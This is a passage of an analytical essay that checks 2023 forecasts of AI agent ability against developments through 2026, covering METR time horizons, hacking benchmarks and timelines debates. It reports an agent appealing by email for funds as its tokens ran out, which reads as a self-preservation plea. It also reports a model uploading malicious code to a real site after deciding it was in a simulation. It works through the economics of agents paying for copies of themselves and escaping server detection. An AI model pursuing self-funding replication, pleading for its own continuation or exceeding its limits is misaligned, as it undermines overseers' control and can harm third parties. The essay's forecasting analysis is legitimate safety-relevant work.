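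In 2023, Suleyman correctly identified some of the obstacles, including planning over many steps and reliable memory. According to Andon Labs, the agent Mona placed strange orders because it forgot earlier purchases once they dropped out of the text it could read. Suleyman seems to have underestimated how much else a business needs. One of Andon Labs' founders said Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks individually but might lack something more strategic.

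### Agents that pay for themselves

The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate* imagines a programming agent that starts with $50, earns $40 for a job and spends $30 on the model that does the work. Once its balance passes $150, it sets up a copy and gives it $50. At $10 profit a job, that takes 11 jobs. More generally, an agent that earns *r* a day and spends *k* can save a starting sum *S* for a copy in

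*S* / (*r* − *k*) days,

provided that *r* is greater than *k*. If the cost of a job rose from $30 to $40, the imaginary agent would never make a copy. Cheaper models would help it, but they would help its competitors as well, and the essay expects them to drive down the price of easy work. It also says that current agents still get stuck too often to support themselves.

Some agents are already trying to earn money. On 31 July 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord received an email from an agent on iLands, a platform where agents run on a limited balance of tokens. In the subject line, the agent wrote that it had 49 days of funds left and no way to earn more. In the body, it wrote that it had 5,163 tokens and used about 168 a day, which would last only about 31 days. In the 12 days since its creation, it had written three articles, received 22 likes and earned nothing. It said that several hundred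 other agents were in the same position.

The email is weak evidence that the agent feared being shut down, since the platform had made running out of tokens the obvious thing to write about. It's also unclear how much a person guided it. But an appeal for sympathy costs almost nothing to send, and Truth Terminal's gifts suggest that agents may find it easier to attract donations than to run a shop.

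The experiments so far have shown the easier kinds of income but not the kind that would let agents multiply:

| Kind of income | Best evidence | Shown by December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit in a simulation | Opus 5 turned $500 into $11,182 on average | Yes |
| Real profit with human help | Later weeks of Project Vend | Yes, on a small scale |
| Real profit without human help | All 15 of Andon Labs' online businesses lost money | No |
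| Steady income that covers running costs and pays for copies | No known case | No |

To pay for copies of itself, an agent needs income that covers the cost of the model, continues after the first success and is under the agent's own control. A simulation leaves out real customers and the limits of real markets. Human helpers do the jobs an agent can't do and stop its worst mistakes. When people use agents for extortion, they presumably keep any proceeds.

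That could happen well before any AI passes Suleyman's test. At the rental prices Palisade's researchers quoted, $100 a day would pay for the processors needed to run both an agent built on a small open-weight model and one copy of it. Over six months that is about $18,000, less than 2% of a million dollars.

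## Researchers' dated forecasts of agent ability

An agent that runs a shop, breaks into a server or pays for copies of itself has to keep making sensible decisions over many steps. Three texts from 2023 predicted when AI would be able to do this. In May, Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) listed what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. In June, Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) described the models of 2030. In November, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated when AI could take over nearly all remote work in *AI Timelines* (2023), which Habryka moderated. These forecasts are about capability, so they can be right even if no agent ever harms anyone.

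### Time horizons

Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, proposed asking how long a person would need to match an AI system, because he thought it was becoming less useful to ask whether a system was an AGI. A "*t*-AGI" beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* per task. A one-minute AGI can answer questions about a short text, a one-day AGI can negotiate a business deal or develop an app, and a one-month AGI can found a start-up. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were already one-second AGIs, were nearly one-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

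He expected task length to matter because the longer a task runs, the further a model gets from the situations it saw in training. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and time.

Nobody has measured *t*-AGI directly, but METR's time horizons come close. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure: the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the fitted chance that the agent succeeds has the form

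1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. The horizon for 80% success is much shorter. With β = 1, for example, it would be a quarter of *h*.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

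Horizons have grown quickly:

| Model and release date | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Best public model, March 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models, November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The Opus 4.5 figure is from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, and the Opus 4.6 figure is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues reported the 27-hour figure in November 2026, using a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

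The first and last rows alone give a slower rate, of 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. But those rows come from different sets of tasks, and the choice of tasks greatly affects the estimate. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

Individual figures can be very uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had only guessed how long people would need for some of them. METR warned that its old tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which is partly why it wrote new ones.

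A bigger problem is that little ordinary work resembles the tests. METR says its time-horizon chart doesn't show that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* noted that people often share it to suggest this. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly scored by computer, and the human completion times are for people new to a project, who are slower than experienced employees. Agents do worse when a task is messier or when a person judges the result as a whole.

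METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in the companies' own research. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam estimated some of the METR figures from models' general benchmark scores. Even if the ratios are several times too high, the gap between tests and real work is still large.

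That gap is less reassuring for hacking than for running a hidden business for months. Running the business is messy work, while hacking is much more like METR's tests because an attack either succeeds or fails.

### Ngo's list for the end of 2025

Ngo put the probability of each prediction on his list above 50%. He really expected most of them to come true in about two years, by the spring of 2025, and added nine months in case other people judged them more strictly. These are the items that bear most on what agents can do:

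| Prediction | At the end of 2025 | In December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps by itself, except the most complex | Mostly right | Right |
| AI beats any person at any computer task that takes an office worker ten minutes | Wrong as worded | Not shown |
| AI passes ARC's replication tests of early 2023 | Probably right | Almost certainly right |
| AI still can't copy itself out of secure servers, or avoid detection if cloud companies try to find it | Right | No known exception |
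| AI has human-level awareness of its own situation | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| AIs cooperate on a complex task without training for it | Unclear | Probably right |
| People are still better at pursuing a plan over several days | Right | Right for running a shop, doubtful for software |
| People are still better at finding new theorems, though AI has proved at least one | Right | Overtaken |

The prediction about apps was largely accurate. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was already building an app with Replit's agent, though he gave it many instructions. In 2026 agents launched small online businesses without human help.

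The ten-minute prediction failed mainly because of the word "any", since one office task that AI does badly refutes it. In late 2025, people still had to save the agents in Anthropic's shop from bad deals that a competent manager would have turned down in a few minutes.

Ngo meant the replication tests that OpenAI described in a report accompanying GPT-4. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of those exact tests. But by the summer of 2025 the best models passed well over half of the British government's simplified replication tasks, so they would probably have done well on the earlier tests too.

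Situational awareness is harder to judge. Ngo's definition included understanding how one's actions affect the world. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a real public website after reasoning its way to the false conclusion that the site was part of a simulation. Models have a great deal of information about what they are, but this doesn't amount to human-level awareness of the setting they are acting in.

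The last two rows show how much changed in a year. At the end of 2025 the longest measured time horizon was under five hours, so people were clearly better at plans lasting several days. The later horizon of 27 hours is more than three working days, though only at 50% reliability and on tidy tasks. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a mathematics paper into a top journal that year. By the summer she had decided that this prediction had failed, though in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of her own forecasts, she judged the case more ambiguous than she had first assumed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Ngo made no claim about 2026 in his list, so none of this counts against him.

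He did make one in the comments. Kokotajlo asked how long it would be before a souped-up AutoGPT could work coherently towards a goal for several days. Ngo's "very haphazard" answer was that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, which put such agents six or seven years away, in 2029 or 2030. He added that he could be persuaded to double or halve the rate. Tenfold growth in 18 months is a doubling every

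18 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 5.4 months.

METR's estimate is about 6.5 months since 2019, 4.3 months since 2023, and 3.6 months in its latest update. Ngo's guess was therefore very good for a number he made up on the spot, though it implied slightly slower progress than METR estimates.

Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He thought AIs good at half-hour tasks would need only a little more training to manage much longer ones, and would then speed up AI research. He also thought AI would be able to do everything on Ngo's list of human strengths by the end of 2027, except perhaps manual labor. The shrinking doubling times fit his view better than Ngo's, although the last part of this section discusses another possible reason for them.

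Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that task length is the wrong measure. Summarizing a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but Byrnes thought that language models would soon do the first and would never do the second without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that models wouldn't become capable of all one-month tasks at once, but thought these abilities would arrive closer together than people expected. METR's results on judgment support Byrnes's point that tasks of the same length can differ enormously in difficulty. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that his "never" was much too strong.

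### Steinhardt's copies and speeds

Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, called the typical large model of 2030 "GPT2030". He expected it to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. He also expected it to run in an enormous number of copies, reasoning that a company that can afford to train a model already owns enough computers to run that many.

He started from GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ to process one token. The computing power that trained it could therefore produce about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or 500 tokens, so this amounts to

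9 × 10¹¹ / 500 ≈ 1.8 billion minutes,

or about 3,400 years of human thought.

To get to 2030, Steinhardt assumed that training would use 33,000 times as much computing power (compute) as GPT-3's did. Under a standard rule for balancing model size against data, the compute needed to run a model grows with the square root of the compute used to train it, so the ratio of training compute to running compute would grow by a factor of about 180. GPT-3 was also about four times larger than it should have been for its training compute, so a well-designed model would need a quarter as much compute to run. Together these factors give 2.5 million years.

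Steinhardt then lowered the 180 to 100, because companies might run short of data, and published a figure of 1.8 million years. His rounded factors multiply to about 1.4 million (3,400 × 4 × 100), but the difference is small compared with his range of 400,000 to 10 million. These are years of thinking around the clock, so 1.8 million of them would equal nearly 8 million working years of 2,000 hours each.

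Steinhardt based his speed estimate on measurements. In April 2023 GPT-4 wrote 370 words a minute, about the speed of human thought, and GPT-3.5 wrote 1,200. Larger models would be slower, but better hardware and software would make them faster, and companies would want them fast enough to be pleasant to use. After looking at the data for more than ten hours, Steinhardt was still very unsure which effect would be larger. His median was five times human speed, with a range from half to 20 times. A company could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. Dividing the total output by *k* makes each copy *k*² times as fast, so with *k* = 5, a model that started at five times human speed could run at 5 × 25 = 125 times human speed.

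Models reached the predicted speed almost immediately. A later comment on *What will GPT-2030 look like?* reported that a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 produced about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release, six times the human rate, and later slowed to about 1,200. Tokens per minute have since become a worse measure of speed, because newer models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act. METR's comparison of whole tasks avoids this, and its result, "several times faster," is close to Steinhardt's median.

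The number of copies is harder to check, because companies generally don't publish the figures needed to calculate it. Steinhardt guessed that GPT-4's training budget was worth 130,000 years of work, so reaching 1.8 million years required a 14-fold increase by 2030. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, cites Epoch AI data showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If OpenAI's share of that capacity had stayed the same and each copy still needed as much computing power as GPT-4, the increase would have taken a little over two years, until the middle of 2025. Those are big assumptions, and stronger models may well need more computing power. Still, 1.8 million years now looks more cautious than extravagant for 2030. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a single hacking benchmark in 2026.

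Having many copies is useful only if each can work for a while without help. Steinhardt's "very rough" guess was that GPT2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. At five times human speed, someone would need to check on it every several hours. The best public models of November 2026 could already complete METR's tidy tasks of several human-equivalent days about half the time. By that measure, his forecast was up to four years too late, though Naam's figures suggest that the models still need help much sooner in real research.

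Kokotajlo thought at the time that the guess made little sense. He believed an AI that could work reliably for a day on many different tasks would very quickly learn to work for weeks, months or years.

### Hacking

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to most change work that used skills models were good at, had data that was quick to collect, and could be broken into reliable pieces or checked automatically. He argued that hacking met all three conditions. A model could search huge amounts of code for a known kind of flaw without getting bored, and it could easily check whether an attack had worked. It could also practice on open-source software before attacking anyone's system. He predicted that such a model could attack many targets at once.

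The biggest jump came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing to secure their own software. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the model clearly more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks.

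Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and separated two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

The jump in exploit ability was real. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which weakens some skeptics' claim that the two models were equally good. In one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

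The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on their code, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it. The browser maker Mozilla, however, considered the model as good as elite security researchers.

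An agent "as good as elite researchers" is not quite superhuman in skill, but thousands of copies working without rest can do things that no human team can. Steinhardt had described this situation for 2030. His forecast came largely true early, which doesn't make it wrong, because he predicted what models would be like in 2030, not when they would first reach that level. But anyone who used it to plan for danger in 2030 would have found by 2026 that they had planned for too late a date.

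Exploit benchmarks also understate how vulnerable ordinary companies are. Several real break-ins in 2026 needed only a guessed password or login details left in public.

### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil

In 2023 Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, Kokotajlo at OpenAI and Erdil at Epoch AI. All three had spent hundreds of hours on the question of when AI would transform the world. They gave medians for when AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the day, and all have since moved or restated their views:

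| Forecaster | November 2023 | Around the start of 2025 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | 4 years (2027) | AGI in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years (2036) | Much sooner, perhaps the early 2030s | No new date for this question |
| Erdil | 40 years (about 2063) | About 2055 | 2040 for full automation |

The entries in each row don't all answer the same question, so small differences between them mean little.

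Much of the original disagreement was about how AI learns to do long tasks. Someone balancing a broom gets feedback within a second, but someone running a company may wait months or years to learn whether a decision was right. Under the "horizon length hypothesis", training an AI for tasks with slow feedback takes far more computing power. Cotra had given this hypothesis a lot of weight in her earlier model of AI progress. Kokotajlo thought companies could train almost entirely on short tasks and add a much smaller number of long ones as a "cherry on top". He imagined 100 trillion very short predictions followed by at most 100 million tasks of a million seconds (about 12 days) each.

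By the time of the debate Cotra mostly agreed, but she still expected problems. Models were bad at learning new skills from a few examples, and they behaved erratically when something unusual happened. As an example, she cited the failure of ARC Evals' agents to set up Bitcoin wallets. None of these problems seemed insurmountable to her, but each could add time, and Kokotajlo's four-year timeline left little room for delay. She put about a 25% chance on progress being as fast as he expected or faster.

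Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model based on computing power captured most of what mattered, and said he would roughly agree with Cotra if he were sure of it. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI, so he assumed much longer timescales. He expected the systems of 2033 to be valuable but to lose coherence over long chains of thought and fail in bizarre ways, much as GPT-4 reportedly couldn't play tic-tac-toe.

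They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Erdil thought that if things usually take longer than expected, a forecaster should multiply the whole expected wait by some factor. Kokotajlo replied that this correction suits plans imagined step by step but not trends, since nobody halves the slope of a steady exponential curve to be safe. This was a good argument, but it depends on having the right curve, and in 2023 there was no established curve for the length of tasks agents could complete.

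Since then, models have improved at long tasks faster than Cotra and Erdil expected. Cotra had helped fund new agent tests, with tasks that take experts from 15 minutes to a few hours, and thought models would need two to three years to master them. Around the start of 2025 she wrote that models were on course to master them in 12 to 18 months, which was the main reason she moved her forecasts earlier. But she had also expected a useful agent for booking flights and ordering groceries by then, and she still didn't have one.

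In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By early March she thought this was much too conservative, since Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, so she seems to have given up on her forecast too soon, although METR's change of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

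In Erdil's median scenario, AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and single AI companies would earn $30 billion a year in about ten. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, after less than two years. Early in 2025, a reviewer of the debate pointed out that revenue was on course to reach $30 billion in about three years. Erdil then shortened his median for remote work from 40 years to 30. He didn't shorten it further because he thought coherence over long tasks was still improving roughly on trend. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. His expected wait had fallen from 40 years to about 14, close to Cotra's in 2023. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI,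 would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

Kokotajlo's date has moved back and forth. *AI 2027*, the scenario he published with colleagues in April 2025, roughly followed his median when they began writing it, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By August 2026 he gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI itself was helping. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and all of them, including Kokotajlo, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and its study was so heavily redacted that the evidence is hard to check. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published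 in a hurry.

During the debate Kokotajlo had also written a fast scenario to see how the others would react to each step. In it, an improved model would become a popular general-purpose agent in late 2024, AI would roughly double the productivity of engineers at the leading companies by late 2025, and superintelligence would arrive in the third quarter of 2026. Before any of these steps happened, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, Cotra at 20% and Erdil at 6%. They said they would raise their estimates to 90%, 75% and 30% if events reached the late-2025 stage on time.

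The scenario's last step did not happen, and the earlier ones came late. The first agent to cause that kind of excitement was probably OpenClaw, in January 2026, more than a year later than in the scenario. If METR's November estimate means that engineers' productivity had doubled by then, that step took about 36 months instead of 21. Their productivity may have doubled sooner, since a company has to more than double its engineers' output to double its overall progress. Kokotajlo later said that the scenario was about a year faster than his real median. His 2027 date for remote work has not yet passed, but agents still can't run a café at a profit, so they would have to improve a lot within a year.

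### Scaffolds and training

Many people in 2023, including Herd and Mowshowitz, expected better scaffolds to turn existing models into capable agents. Most of the gain in time horizons seems to have come from training instead.

The timing is one reason to think that reinforcement learning contributed more to the gains than better scaffolds did. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. Scaffolds had been spreading since the spring of 2023, but companies began to use much more reinforcement learning later, first in reasoning models such as o1 and then to train agents directly. Progress has also been fastest where this kind of training works best. Newsroom America, summarizing *MIT Technology Review*, explained that reinforcement learning drove the gains in coding and mathematics, where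 a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear. If better scaffolds had caused most of the progress, there would be less reason for it to differ so much between kinds of task.

The scaffolds have changed less than the models. OpenClaw runs much the same loop as AutoGPT but can do far more. ARC Evals saw a hint of this in 2023 when it tested two versions of GPT-4.

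No one seems to have measured how much of the improvement in agents came from better models and how much from better scaffolds. METR picks a scaffold to suit each new model, from simple loops to commercial products such as Claude Code, so its time horizons include both. A proper test would run 2023 models in 2026 scaffolds, and 2026 models in 2023 scaffolds. Even then, the two effects wouldn't simply add up, because a scaffold that lets an agent take a thousand steps helps a great deal only if the model doesn't get stuck after ten.

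Scaffolds have mattered more for what agents can access than for how well they reason. OpenClaw's scheduler, saved files and logins give an agent more chances to be useful or do harm, without making it better at reasoning.

The role of training also affects how to extrapolate the trend. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing power and could no longer be expanded so cheaply. If that is right, the acceleration since 2024 was partly a one-time boost rather than the start of the runaway growth that Kokotajlo predicted. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November showed no slowdown yet, but this doesn't settle the question, because both explanations predict fast growth up to then.

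Almost any programmer can write a scaffold, but training a leading model takes a company with many processors. Dangerous abilities have therefore tended to arrive with new models from a few companies. This has given outside testers a chance to measure those abilities and let Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview. A company loses this control over a model once it publishes the weights.
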